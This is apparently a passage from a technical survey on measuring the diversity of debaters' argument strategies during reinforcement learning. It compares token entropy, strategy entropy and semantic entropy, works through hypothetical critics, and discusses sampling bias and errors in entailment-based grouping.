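Visser and colleagues also showed how much the choice of system affects the result. They sorted the same 505 inferences from the Clinton–Trump debate twice, first by Walton's schemes and then by Jean Wagemans' Periodic Table of Arguments, which defines its 36 types by a few formal features, such as whether the premise and conclusion state facts, values or policies. They found 38 kinds of argument with the first system and 21 with the second. Both counts are valid, and annotators agreed about equally well under the two systems, with scores of 0.72 and 0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement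 and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The choice of division can reverse the trend in a debater's diversity over training, because a finer division can raise the figure more for some checkpoints than for others. Suppose an early critic makes two objections equally often, that the proposer left out the case where a variable is zero and that the proposer's value is unattainable. A later critic objects only to omitted cases, but spreads its objections evenly over four kinds: zero, negative numbers, equal values and a different order of events. Diversity falls from 0.69 nats to zero if all omitted-case objections count as one strategy, but rises from 0.69 to 1.39 if each kind counts separately. The entropy under a fine division equals the entropy under the coarse one plus the average entropy inside the coarse classes, so splitting classes can raise the figure but never lower it.

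The right division depends on the purpose. Macagno and colleagues compare the problem to classifying animals, where biologists need far more detail than lawyers do. To find out which flaws a critic has stopped exposing, researchers should separate objections that expose different flaws, which would favour the finer list in the last example. To find out whether a critic is winning because the judge trusts it, they may only need to separate objections the judge can check from those it has to take on the critic's word.

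All the classes in the list should be equally specific. Bar-Haim and colleagues first planned to use ready-made headings from a debating website, but dropped them partly because some were much more specific than others. Adjusting the classes after seeing how well annotators agree is also risky, because merging classes lowers the measured diversity even though the arguments haven't changed. Visser and colleagues describe an earlier study that merged nine schemes into four, apparently only to improve agreement.

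### Variety on one question and across many

A debater's range on one question is the set of strategies it might use if the same turn were sampled repeatedly. Its range across questions is the set it uses over a whole collection of problems. For example, two critics might each review the same four flawed solutions. The first always uses the same strategy on a given solution but a different one for each of the four, so the entropy of its strategies is zero on each solution and 1.39 nats when its speeches are pooled. The second always chooses evenly between the same two strategies, so its entropy is 0.69 nats both on each solution and overall. The second critic is therefore more varied on any one solution but less varied across all four.

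If every question has the same number of speeches, the pooled entropy can't be lower than the average entropy on single questions. The difference between the two measures how much the choice of strategy depends on the question. A large difference may be a good sign, since a skilled critic should fit its objection to the flaw. It can also mean that the critic habitually uses one strategy for each type of problem, whether or not that strategy exposes the error.

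When training compares critiques of the same solution, only the second critic provides different strategies to compare. Even then, sampling more critiques won't help if only a third strategy can expose the flaw.

Researchers need repeated samples of the same turn on many questions to tell whether a critic matches its strategy to each problem or picks strategies at random. With only one speech per question, both kinds of critic can produce the same totals. Studies of human speakers face this limit. Visser and colleagues found that personal attacks made up 15% of Trump's arguments and 7% of Clinton's, and that Trump appealed to fear ten times and Clinton once. These figures describe each speaker's range across the issues of one evening, but not what else either candidate might have said in answer to the same question. With a language model, researchers can find this out by sampling its answer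 again.

Comparing arguments on a single question may call for a different classification than comparing them across questions. Key points work well on a single question because they separate objections that a general scheme would merge. But each key point belongs to one topic, which makes them a poor fit for comparisons across questions. The final dataset of Bar-Haim and colleagues has 243 key points for 28 topics, so a debater that argued from consequences on every topic would appear to make a new argument each time. Comparisons across questions need categories of strategy that apply to more than one topic.

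## Why token entropy and strategic diversity can move apart

If every speech has a strategy label, the uncertainty about what a critic will write is exactly the sum of two parts: the uncertainty about its strategy, and the uncertainty that remains once the strategy is known. Training can increase one part while decreasing the other. Token entropy reflects only the sum, and strategy contributes little to that sum in a speech of ordinary length.

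### Splitting the entropy of a speech

Suppose a critic writes critique y of a solution x with probability π(y | x), and a sorter gives each critique one strategy s. The probability of a strategy, P(s | x), is the total probability of all the critiques that use it. The probability of a particular critique is then the probability of its strategy times its probability among critiques with that strategy:

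π(y | x) = P(s | x) · π(y | s, x)

Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum, and averaging over the critiques that the model would write gives

H(Y | x) = H(S | x) + H(Y | S, x)

The left side is the sequence entropy. The first term on the right is the strategy entropy, which measures strategic diversity on this one solution. The second, which we can call "wording entropy", is the uncertainty that remains when the strategy is known. It also covers the order of points, the layout and the choice of evidence. A finer classification of strategies moves entropy from the second term to the first and leaves the total unchanged.

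The equation holds because the text of a critique determines its label. If a sorter gave the same critique different labels on different runs, the inconsistency would add to the measured strategy entropy, and the two terms would no longer sum to the sequence entropy.

### Two ways a critic can change

A hypothetical critic reviews the flawed solution to the cubic problem in critiques of exactly 200 tokens. At an early checkpoint it uses four strategies equally often: pointing out that the proposer's condition is necessary but not sufficient, showing that the proposer's value of E is unattainable, deriving the true minimum, and objecting that the proposer never gave values of x, y and z that reach its answer. The strategy entropy is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats. The token entropy averages 0.05 nats, or 10 nats over the whole critique. The other 8.61 nats are wording entropy, equivalent to about 5,500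 equally likely ways of writing up each strategy.

Training could narrow this critic's strategies until it shows that the value is unattainable in seven critiques out of eight, points out the insufficient condition in the eighth, and never uses the other two strategies. Its strategy entropy then falls to 0.38 nats, equivalent to about 1.5 equally common strategies. But if it also varies its phrasing more, its token entropy could rise to 0.08 nats and its sequence entropy to 16. A researcher who watched only token entropy would conclude that the critic had become more varied.

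Training could instead produce a scripted critic, which keeps all four strategies at equal probability but learns an almost fixed text for each. Its token entropy drops to 0.01 nats and its sequence entropy to 2 nats. The choice of strategy still accounts for 1.39 of those 2 nats, and the remaining 0.61 amount to fewer than two wordings per strategy. This looks like entropy collapse, but the critic can still raise every objection it could before.

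| Critic | Strategy probabilities | Nats per token | Nats per critique | Strategy entropy | Wording entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.05 | 10 | 1.39 | 8.61 |
| Narrow | 7/8, 1/8 | 0.08 | 16 | 0.38 | 15.62 |
| Scripted | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.01 | 2 | 1.39 | 0.61 |

The narrow critic is worse for debate. Suppose another proposer answers 16, and suitable values of x, y and z do give that product. A critic could show that this answer is wrong only by deriving a smaller value, which a critic with the narrow critic's habits would never do.

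If the early critic lost three of its four strategies but kept the same wording entropy, its token entropy would fall only from 0.050 to 0.043 nats.

### When low token entropy does prove narrowing

Strategy entropy can't exceed sequence entropy, because wording entropy can't be negative. Suppose a later checkpoint of the same critic averages 0.002 nats per token over 200-token critiques. The sequence entropy is then 0.4 nats, so the strategy entropy must have fallen from 1.39 to at most 0.4. A critic that started with four equally likely strategies must have narrowed them if its average is below about 0.007 nats per token for 200-token critiques, or 0.0014 for 1,000-token critiques.

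Even then, a critic may sometimes use the rarer strategies. If it used one strategy 92% of the time and divided the rest equally among the other three, its strategy entropy would be 0.37 nats, within the limit. Eight samples would include a given rarer strategy about 19% of the time, compared with 90% when all four are equally likely.

To apply the limit, researchers need the entropy of the whole critique, not the average per token. The limit applies to each solution separately, so it doesn't restrict how much a critic's arguments can vary from one solution to another.

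### Strategies chosen in private reasoning

Many language models write out private reasoning before they write the text that others see. If a critic does this, it may choose its strategy before the first token of its speech. With R for the reasoning and Y for the speech, the total entropy is

H(R, Y | x) = H(R | x) + H(Y | R, x)

A program that records token entropy over the speech takes the reasoning as given, so it measures only the last term. If the reasoning ends with a decision to show that the value is unattainable, the strategy is settled before the speech begins, and uncertainty about which strategy the critic would choose doesn't add to the entropy of the visible tokens. A critic that chooses its strategy while reasoning could therefore average 0.002 nats per visible token and still use all four strategies equally often. Applying the limit in the previous section to that average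 would lead to the wrong conclusion that the critic's range of strategies had narrowed.

Including the reasoning tokens makes the limit valid again, because reasoning and speech together determine the strategy. But private reasoning can be thousands of tokens long, so the total entropy will usually be far too large to rule anything out. High entropy in the reasoning isn't evidence of strategic diversity either, since a critic could consider many objections in private and choose the same one every time.

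*When Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports a related effect in models that answer questions about images. The experiments measured how well entropy separates a model's mistakes from its correct answers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which reasoned before every answer, the entropy of the answer scored 0.492 and the entropy of the reasoning scored 0.647. The model had already settled on its answer before it began to state it. The effect varies between models, and answer entropy still scored 0.716 for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking.

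### How training can separate wording from strategy

If a judge responds to the objection and not to its phrasing, the reward favours some strategies over others but is indifferent to their wording. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, describe how this could narrow a model's strategies. They study reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Suppose U₁ and U₂ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of two solutions, meaning the directions in which to change the weights to make each more likely. Training on the second solution with advantage A and learning rate η changes the log-probability of the first by about

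η · A · (U₁ · U₂)

If the product U₁ · U₂ is positive, rewarding one solution also makes the other more likely. Huang and colleagues define a strategy as a group of solutions that reinforce one another and respond similarly to updates on other solutions. To check whether such groups match what a reader would call a method, they compared pairs of correct solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model. Pairs that used the same mathematical method reinforced each other much more than pairs that used different methods, which had little effect on each other or made each other less likely.

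If critiques behave in the same way, rewarding one statement of an objection will also make its paraphrases more likely. A strategy can therefore take over while its wording stays varied, as in the narrow critic. Huang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions about learning rate and response length, several common training methods will with high probability concentrate almost all probability on a single strategy for each question. Going from m equally likely strategies to one removes ln m nats of entropy over strategies, which is 1.39 nats for four strategies, the early critic's figure. When they had another model list the distinct methods for each of 1,000 maths problems, the smallest number for any problem was four. The proof allows for exceptions, and some trained models keep several approaches.

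Attempts to prevent entropy collapse can widen the gap. Developers often add an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for being less certain about its next token. Wang, Yu and colleagues, who identified the forking tokens, warn that a bonus also raises entropy at the many positions where the model should be nearly certain. A model can earn the whole bonus by adding wording entropy. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) similarly argues that a model can keep its token entropy high by choosing at random among tokens that look plausible but lead to invalid reasoning.

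A reward for correct formatting can work the other way and produce something like the scripted critic. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, divide the vocabulary into "scaffold" tokens, such as connectives and formatting, and content tokens. If the scaffold tokens have total probability q at some position, the token entropy there is

H = H(q) + q · H(scaffold) + (1 − q) · H(content)

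Total token entropy is the sum of H(q), the uncertainty about whether the next token will be scaffold or content, and two terms for the uncertainty within each group. In a constructed example, the position with the higher total entropy has only 0.08 nats of content entropy, while the position with the lower total has 1.34. At the first position, the model is unsure which connective to write but almost sure of the substance. Training on format can lower total entropy without changing the variety of content.

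Papamichalis and Ruane found that scaffold uncertainty accounted for 26 to 41% of the highest-entropy fifth of positions in models trained heavily on maths or on the outputs of stronger reasoning models. But scaffold tokens aren't always filler. In one reasoning model, the choice of connective carried 0.81 nats of information about the content token that followed. A debater that writes "suppose" instead of "therefore" may well be choosing a different argument.

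### Token entropy falls while variety remains

The experiments that test whether token entropy and diversity can move apart use maths problems, puzzles and software agents. They can show token entropy changing in real models without a matching change in other kinds of variety, but none of them measures the strategies of debaters.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) report a result similar to the case of the scripted critic in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*. When they trained MiMO-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text, its token entropy collapsed, but what they call semantic entropy stayed high and tracked the model's accuracy. In Qwen models, semantic entropy rose steadily during training. They conclude that a fall in token entropy can mislead researchers into thinking a model has stopped exploring, when it has only become sure of routine steps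 such as arithmetic.

How far this supports the scripted critic depends on what their semantic entropy measures. They extracted phrases of three to five units from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions. This gave them a list of planning phrases such as "let's try a different approach". Their semantic entropy is the entropy of the frequencies with which a model uses these phrases. *Semantic Uncertainty* had already used the term for the entropy over whole answers grouped by meaning.

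A model can therefore score higher by varying its planning phrases without changing its method. The score also rose with response length in the experiments, and longer solutions have more room for remarks about cases and changes of approach. A critic could also score well by introducing the unattainable-value objection in ten different ways. So the result is good evidence that average token entropy can hide variety in a small but important part of a text, but weaker evidence that the models kept several ways of solving each problem.

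Wang, Xu and colleagues also found that most tokens in planning phrases had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens belonged to planning phrases. The rest often reflected choices of phrasing or calculation that didn't change the direction of the solution, so averaging only over high-entropy tokens would still not isolate the choice of strategy.

### Token entropy holds up while variety is lost

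The same experiments tested an entropy bonus on Qwen2.5-7B. The bonus raised token entropy and made responses longer, but the model scored 57.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems, compared with 77.6% for ordinary GRPO. On AMC competition problems it scored slightly higher than GRPO, 50.3% compared with 46.7%. The MATH-500 result shows that a model can become less certain of its next token without getting better at finding solutions.

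In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) measured both token entropy and the variety of final answers. They sampled 32 responses to each question from models before and after reinforcement learning, and calculated answer entropy from how often each final answer appeared. For ProRL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 while answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, token entropy rose from 0.18 to 0.29 while answer entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61. Accuracy improved from 54.5% to 65.4% for ProRL and from 43.0% to 61.3% for the DAPO model.

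Each response has one final answer, just as it has one strategy, so the same split works with answers in place of strategies. These two models changed in the same directions as the narrow critic. But the token figures are averages per token, so the entropy of whole responses may have changed differently if their length changed.

In three other models that Wu and colleagues tested, token entropy and answer entropy both fell, but token entropy was still a poor guide to which model gave more varied answers. Skywork-OR1-7B and AceReason-7B were trained from the same model, and Skywork ended up with lower token entropy (0.16 against 0.23) but higher answer entropy (0.54 against 0.50). The order was the same on all five benchmarks.

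A model can give fewer different answers without losing strategies. When a question has one right answer, training is meant to concentrate the model on that answer, but the model may still reach it by several methods. In an example from *DyJR* (2026), a model found the number of digits in a large number in one solution by pairing prime factors to write it as 243 · 10¹⁵, and in another by taking its logarithm. Because both solutions reach the same answer, the difference in strategy would add nothing to answer entropy.

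Wu and colleagues also counted the questions that each model solved at least once, taking between 1,024 and 16,384 samples per question in their main comparisons. This count comes closer to measuring a loss of strategies. A later version of ProRL solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. For those 175, every way of reaching the answer had become too rare to appear in the samples. A critic could lose refutations in the same way while winning more often overall.

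Entropy can also stay high when a model's reasoning no longer depends on the problem. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this template collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, in seven environments that included a box-pushing puzzle called Sokoban, web shopping and programming. For reasoning texts Z written in response to inputs X, they use the identity

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

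H(Z | X) is the variety of reasoning on a single input, which token entropy tracks. I(X; Z) is the mutual information, or how much a reasoning text reveals about the input that prompted it. The estimate of I(X; Z) uses the probability the model assigns to each reasoning text after every input in the batch. A text that responds to its problem should be most probable after its own input, while a template will be about as probable after any input.

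During training, mutual information fell before the success rate did, while entropy within single inputs stayed high. Across runs with different training settings, the success rate had only a moderate rank correlation with the researchers' best estimate of mutual information (+0.39), and a very weak one with measures of entropy (between −0.11 and −0.14).

The suggested cause is that the policy gradient has little to reinforce when all the attempts at a problem earn about the same reward. The entropy bonus and the penalty for moving away from the starting model still apply, and they apply equally to every problem. To test this, Wang, Gui and colleagues ran training on Sokoban four times, each time using only a quarter of the problems. With the quarter whose rewards varied most, the success rate reached 21.1% and entropy was 2.02. With the quarter whose rewards varied least, the success rate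 was 11.0%, but entropy was still 1.87. The second-best run had a success rate of 19.5% and an entropy of 1.53, so ranking the runs by entropy would have placed it below the run that reached 11.0%.

If a debate judge gave nearly every critique of a solution the same verdict, the critic might drift towards an all-purpose objection, such as that a step lacks justification, and phrase it in many ways. Mutual information between critiques and solutions would help to detect this, but it doesn't measure strategic diversity. It can be high even if the critic always uses the same strategy, because a critique that quotes the proposer's figures is easy to match to its solution. And a critic that chose at random among four all-purpose objections would have 1.39 nats of strategy entropy on every solution but almost no mutual information.

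Penalising a model for repeating its wording doesn't necessarily stop it from repeating the underlying ideas. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied self-play in which a challenger model invents questions and a solver model learns from them. In an earlier system, the challenger lost reward when the wording of its questions overlapped with others in the same batch. The penalty fell during training as the wording became more varied, but the questions increasingly required the same skills, both within one round of training and from one round to the next. For example, a puzzle about chickens and rabbits can return as a puzzle about cars and wheels with the same solution.

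To detect this kind of repetition, Li and colleagues had a model translate each question into a short program with generic variable names, then compared the programs. They also kept a record of earlier questions, because a penalty that covers only the current batch lets the challenger return to old questions later. After three rounds, their system brought a 4-billion-parameter solver to an average of 50.7% on maths tests, against 49.1% for the earlier system, and it kept improving over two more rounds. Self-play on invented questions is closer to debate than ordinary maths training, since one model's output determines what the other learns. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in maths training that kept the text varied but lost solution approaches.

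### Variety lost in the first few tokens

The variety that training removes may be concentrated in very few tokens. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, studied Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 can make 24 as 4 × 7 − (9 − 5) or as 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. A program can list every valid solution, so Zhou and Li knew which ones a model missed. They grouped solutions into families by the first number and operation, so both of these are in the "4 ×" family.

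A 3-billion-parameter model trained with PPO, another policy-gradient method, generated 320 responses to each of 150 problems. Between training steps 50 and 275, its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, but the share of valid solutions that appeared at least once fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. In a separate GRPO run, the entropy over families among valid solutions fell from 1.585 to 0.760 nats.

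To find where in the text the change occurred, Zhou and Li calculated the probability that the early and late models assigned to the same valid solutions. Between the early and late models in the PPO run, the log-probability fell by 4.50 nats per token on tokens before the first operation and by 0.28 on later tokens. In the GRPO run, it fell by 8.08 and 0.71. The late models were much less likely to begin these solutions, but only slightly less likely to continue them.

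The models could also still finish solutions that they rarely or never produced on their own. When Zhou and Li supplied an opening such as "Let me try: 4 *", the late PPO model reached a valid solution in the chosen family 21.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% without the opening. They also tested 28 families that the early model had used but the late model never produced in 320 samples. Given the opening, the late model completed 52.9% of its attempts in these families, close to the early model's 47.5%.

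Researchers could run the same test on a critic by giving it the first words of an objection that it no longer raises. If it completes the objection well, it can still make the objection but no longer does so unprompted. Its repertoire in debates has still shrunk, because nobody supplies those first words there.

Making the late model's word choices more random recovered few of the lost solutions. On 100 problems, raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 increased the share of valid solutions found from 11.1% to 12.7%, but lowered single-attempt accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. Asking the model for a different method raised the share only to 12.5%. Blending some of its layers with those of the step-50 checkpoint raised the share to 15.2% with no loss of accuracy.

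Families of opening moves only roughly capture strategies, because two solutions can start differently and rest on the same idea. A word problem about baking cookies gives a clearer case. In 10 of its 59 correct responses, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model worked backwards from the final number of cookies. After direct reinforcement learning, the model could still solve the problem, but it never worked backwards in 64 responses. In 53 of them, it set up the same kind of equation for the unknown number.

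OLMo-3, another open model, kept using the backward method on this problem. It used the method in one of 64 responses after training on worked examples, eight after further training on preferences, and six after reinforcement learning. Across these stages, its single-attempt accuracy on six maths benchmarks rose from 44.7% to 61.3%, while the entropy of its first calculation fell only from 1.19 to 1.14 nats. In the Qwen model, that entropy fell from 1.06 to 0.74 nats. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always narrow a model's choices, but the two models differ in too many ways to tell why OLMo-3's didn't narrow.

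## Semantic entropy applied to arguments

A debater can start making fewer distinct arguments while its wording stays varied, so researchers need a measure that ignores wording. Semantic entropy groups sampled texts by meaning and computes entropy over the groups. The result depends on what counts as the same meaning, which is much harder to decide for a debate speech than for a short answer.

### Sampling, grouping and counting

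The method comes from *Semantic Uncertainty*, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed it further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The first step is to sample several answers to the same question from the same model; Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten at temperature 1.

A program then groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that a reader who accepts either one can infer the other. The question counts as part of each answer, so "Paris" can entail "The capital of France is Paris". The program tests for entailment with either a prompted general language model or a small classifier that labels a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. It compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

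The probability of a group c is the total probability of the answers s in it, and semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups:

P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x), summed over the answers s in c

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x)

In an example from *Semantic Uncertainty*, a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The entropy of the three texts is 0.94 nats. Grouping the first two gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33.

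The samples cover only some of the possible answers, so the program rescales the group probabilities to add up to 1. Farquhar and colleagues also use a simpler version, discrete semantic entropy, which takes each group's share of the samples as its probability. They needed it for GPT-4, whose token probabilities were not available at the time, and found that it worked about as well.

The counting version is better for debate speeches. Suppose a critic uses two objections equally often, one in almost fixed wording and the other in thousands of different wordings. Eight samples will contain about four of each. But any single text of the first objection is far more probable than any single text of the second, so weighting the samples by probability gives the first nearly all the weight and puts the entropy close to zero. Farquhar and colleagues average each answer's log-probability over its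 tokens, which mostly removes this problem by making the weights nearly equal, so the result is close to that of counting. For example, two 200-token critiques with log-probabilities of −10 and −15 differ in probability by a factor of about 150, but after averaging their weights are 0.95 and 0.93.

### From unreliable answers to lost arguments

Farquhar and colleagues developed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, wrong answers that can change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy was higher for a randomly chosen wrong answer than for a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time on average, compared with 69% for an entropy that treats every wording as a different answer. The answers averaged 96 characters, much shorter than a 100-word critique, which has about 600.

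High semantic entropy is the warning sign in question answering, but for a critic the concern is a drop in entropy. A drop can also mean that the critic has improved. A critic that can't find the flaw may make a different false objection each time, so its semantic entropy will drop once it learns to find the real one. Researchers can distinguish this improvement from a worrying drop by calculating entropy over sound objections only, on solutions with several known flaws or several valid refutations.

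### Eight critiques and three ways to group them

Suppose researchers take eight critiques of the cubic solution from the hypothetical early critic and eight from the later, narrow one. In the early sample, each of the four objections appears twice. In the late sample, seven critiques show that the proposer's value of E is unattainable and one points out the insufficient condition. The counting version gives three different accounts of the same sixteen texts:

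| Critiques belong together if they | Early groups | Early entropy | Late groups | Late entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reach the same conclusion | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| make the same main objection | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1.39 | 7, 1 | 0.38 |
| entail each other as whole speeches | eight groups of 1 | 2.08 | eight groups of 1 | 2.08 |

All sixteen critiques conclude that the solution is wrong, so grouping by conclusion puts them all in one group and can't measure how their arguments differ. Grouping whole speeches by mutual entailment can create too many groups, because almost any extra detail separates two speeches. For example, if two critiques both show that the value is unattainable, but one adds that E can never fall below about 3.81, the longer critique entails the shorter one but not the reverse, so they are placed in different groups.

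This happens even with simple questions. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) reports tests in which several samples correctly named Canberra as the capital of Australia but added invented details about its region or history. None of the longer answers followed from the shorter ones, and the entropy was near its maximum although almost all the samples agreed on the answer. Farquhar and colleagues report a similar mistake with a question about when a television service launched, where the program put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups.

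The rule also raises a problem in principle for mathematical arguments. In classical logic, a mathematical truth follows from any premises, so any two correct, purely mathematical objections to the cubic solution entail each other, and the rule, read literally, would merge them. In practice, the groups depend on what an entailment model has learned, mostly from everyday sentences, to treat as an inference.

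*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* addresses this problem by extracting a short answer from each sample and grouping those answers. For a critique, the equivalent is one sentence stating the main objection, such as "the proposer's value of E is unattainable". Grouping these sentences brings the measure close to the middle row of the table but drops any secondary objections.

Arguments can reasonably be grouped in more than one way. *Calibrated?* (2026), which groups open-ended medical answers, acknowledges that several groupings are valid at different levels of abstraction and argues that semantic entropy needs only a reasonable one. That may be enough for flagging doubtful answers, but in a comparison of checkpoints, the choice of level can reverse the trend.

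If some speeches raise more than one objection, the entropy can depend on the order of the samples. Suppose critique A raises only the insufficient condition, C raises only the unattainable value, and B raises both and matches either. A program might compare each critique with the first member of each group. If it takes them in the order A, B, C, it groups A with B and leaves C apart, for an entropy of 0.64 nats. If it starts with B, it puts all three together and the entropy is zero. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025), which uses a form of semantic entropy to measure the diversity of a model's output, avoids this by merging all texts connected by a chain of matches. The order then doesn't matter, but a few critiques that combine objections can join otherwise distinct strategies.

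Semantic entropy also can only measure how varied a critic's arguments are on a single question, because critiques of different solutions rarely entail each other even when they use the same strategy. If researchers pooled critiques of a hundred different solutions, they would get close to a hundred groups even if the critic used the same strategy every time.

### Small samples

The counting version of semantic entropy can't exceed ln N when computed from N samples. A critic that chose among 20 objections with equal probability would have a true entropy of 3.00 nats, but an estimate from eight samples could be at most 2.08 nats.

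Even when the true entropy is well below this ceiling, small samples underestimate it on average, because they miss some groups and exaggerate the shares of others. A sample of eight from a critic with four equally likely objections will contain exactly two of each less than 4% of the time, and any other split gives a lower entropy. The measured entropy averages about 1.17 nats, while the true value is 1.39. For the late critic, whose true entropy is 0.38, it averages about 0.30, and about a third of samples contain only the favourite objection and give zero. The measured fall between the checkpoints averages 0.86 nats, while the true fall is 1.01. Averaging over many solutions reduces the noise but not this bias, so a small sample tends to understate how much the critic's range of objections has narrowed.

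McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found the same bias in real models by comparing the counting version with an estimate from 100 samples. They tested corrections from ecology, where researchers face the similar problem of estimating how many species they have not yet seen. The Good–Turing method estimates what share of the total probability belongs to groups already in the sample:

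C = 1 − f₁/N

Here f₁ is the number of groups that appear only once. The Chao–Shen estimator multiplies each observed share by C and gives more weight to groups that a sample of that size would often miss. On biomedical questions with ten samples from Gemma-3-12B, the mean squared error was 1.79 for plain counting, 1.10 for Chao–Shen and 0.69 for a hybrid that McCabe and colleagues designed.

These corrections can mislead on a single question. The late sample has one group that appears once, so C is 7/8 and the Chao–Shen estimate is 0.61 nats, well above the true 0.38. When every critique forms its own group, as in the last row of the table, C is zero and the formula breaks down. In that case, McCabe and colleagues' hybrid estimates the number of groups from the entailment model's probabilities, which are doubtful for long speeches.

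McCabe and Huang (2026) offer a newer correction in *SENECA*. In simulations with ten samples, it had the lowest average error of the estimators they tested whenever there were more groups than samples. They also note that no estimator is unbiased in general.

Taking more samples is simpler, and researchers who train a debater can usually do it. With 100 critiques per solution, the early critic's measured entropy would average about 1.37 nats. Grouping those 100 critiques would take at most 4,950 comparisons, and far fewer if there are only a few groups.

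### Errors on long texts

More samples don't help if the entailment model groups them wrongly. *Semantic Uncertainty* checked its classifier against human labels for 300 short answers and found 92.7% agreement on one dataset and 95.5% on another. Longer texts are harder to group. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, measured a rank correlation of 0.83 between the length of a model's answers and the number of groups, even though the answers averaged only 4.1 words across five question sets. As the number of groups approaches the number of samples, N, the counting version of semantic entropy approaches ln N whatever the texts contain.

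*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) tested entailment models on 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." The average similarity was only 0.29, where 1 would mean full agreement.

Some entailment models also perform worse on long texts. *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters* (2022) reports a drop in performance when the text the model must draw an inference from exceeds 400 tokens. Some experiments in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) truncated each pair of answers to 100 tokens in total. Two 100-word critiques total about 260 tokens, so the same limit would discard more than half of each, possibly including the objection. Nguyen and colleagues write that mathematical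 expressions and code may need a different similarity measure.

Such errors would be less serious if they affected every checkpoint equally. But if training makes critiques longer, diversity measured by grouping critiques by entailment could rise when only the amount of detail has increased. Researchers can check for this by comparing critiques of similar length, or by having people label a sample of pairs from each checkpoint.

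### Degrees of similarity

Grouping treats any two texts as either the same or entirely different. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, replace the groups with a table K of similarities between every pair of samples, scaled so that its diagonal entries add up to 1. Their measure is the von Neumann entropy of K, which applies the usual formula to the table's eigenvalues λ:

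KLE = −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ

For two critiques with similarity s between 0 and 1, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The entropy is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats if the critiques have nothing in common (s = 0), 0.56 at s = 0.5, and zero if they are equivalent (s = 1). Nikitin and colleagues prove that ordinary semantic entropy is a special case, in which samples in different groups have zero similarity. In tests with 12 models on five sets of short-answer questions, their measure generally predicted wrong answers better than semantic entropy did.

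Kernel language entropy could give a critic partial credit for related objections, such as showing that a value is unattainable and objecting that the proposer gave no x, y and z that reach it. But Nikitin and colleagues derive their similarities from entailment labels, counting "neutral" as half of "entailment". Two unrelated objections to the same solution neither entail nor contradict each other, so they would start out half as similar as two paraphrases. A critic with four distinct strategies could then score lower than it should.

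*SAGE* (2026) adds a second term to the similarity measure, based on whether two responses give the same final answer. A parameter controls how strongly the measure separates responses with different answers. For critiques, researchers could compare the main objections instead of the final answers.

Hoche and colleagues argue that how a program compares two answers matters more than which entropy formula it uses. They trained a new model to make the comparison, and adding it to existing methods improved 120 of 126 results. Their training method wouldn't transfer directly to debate, because it assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. That is reasonable when the question has one factual answer, but it would teach a model trained on critiques to treat all valid objections as the same.

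### Working claim by claim

Farquhar and colleagues recognised that mutual entailment suits single statements better than passages with many claims. To check biographies written by GPT-4, they first considered regenerating each sentence and comparing the versions. But the new sentences often covered different aspects of a person's life, such as family in one and profession in another, even when the model's uncertainty about all the facts was low.

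They therefore had a model split each biography into factual claims and, for each claim, write questions that it would answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three more times, and they calculated the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. They averaged the entropy over a claim's questions to score that claim.

For a debater, this procedure removes the variation that researchers want to measure. Suppose a critic claims that the cubic has only one real root at the proposer's value of E. The matching question is how many real roots it has there, and a competent critic will answer "one" every time. The entropy is zero whether the critic makes this objection in every debate or in one of a hundred. The score measures how consistently the model supports a claim when questioned about it, but not which claim it would choose to make.

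Later methods for long texts mostly share this aim. *IUQ* (2026) also uses questions about each claim, partly because methods based on token probabilities work less well as texts get longer. *AGSC* (2026) sorts the parts of a long answer into clusters and combines their uncertainties into one score.

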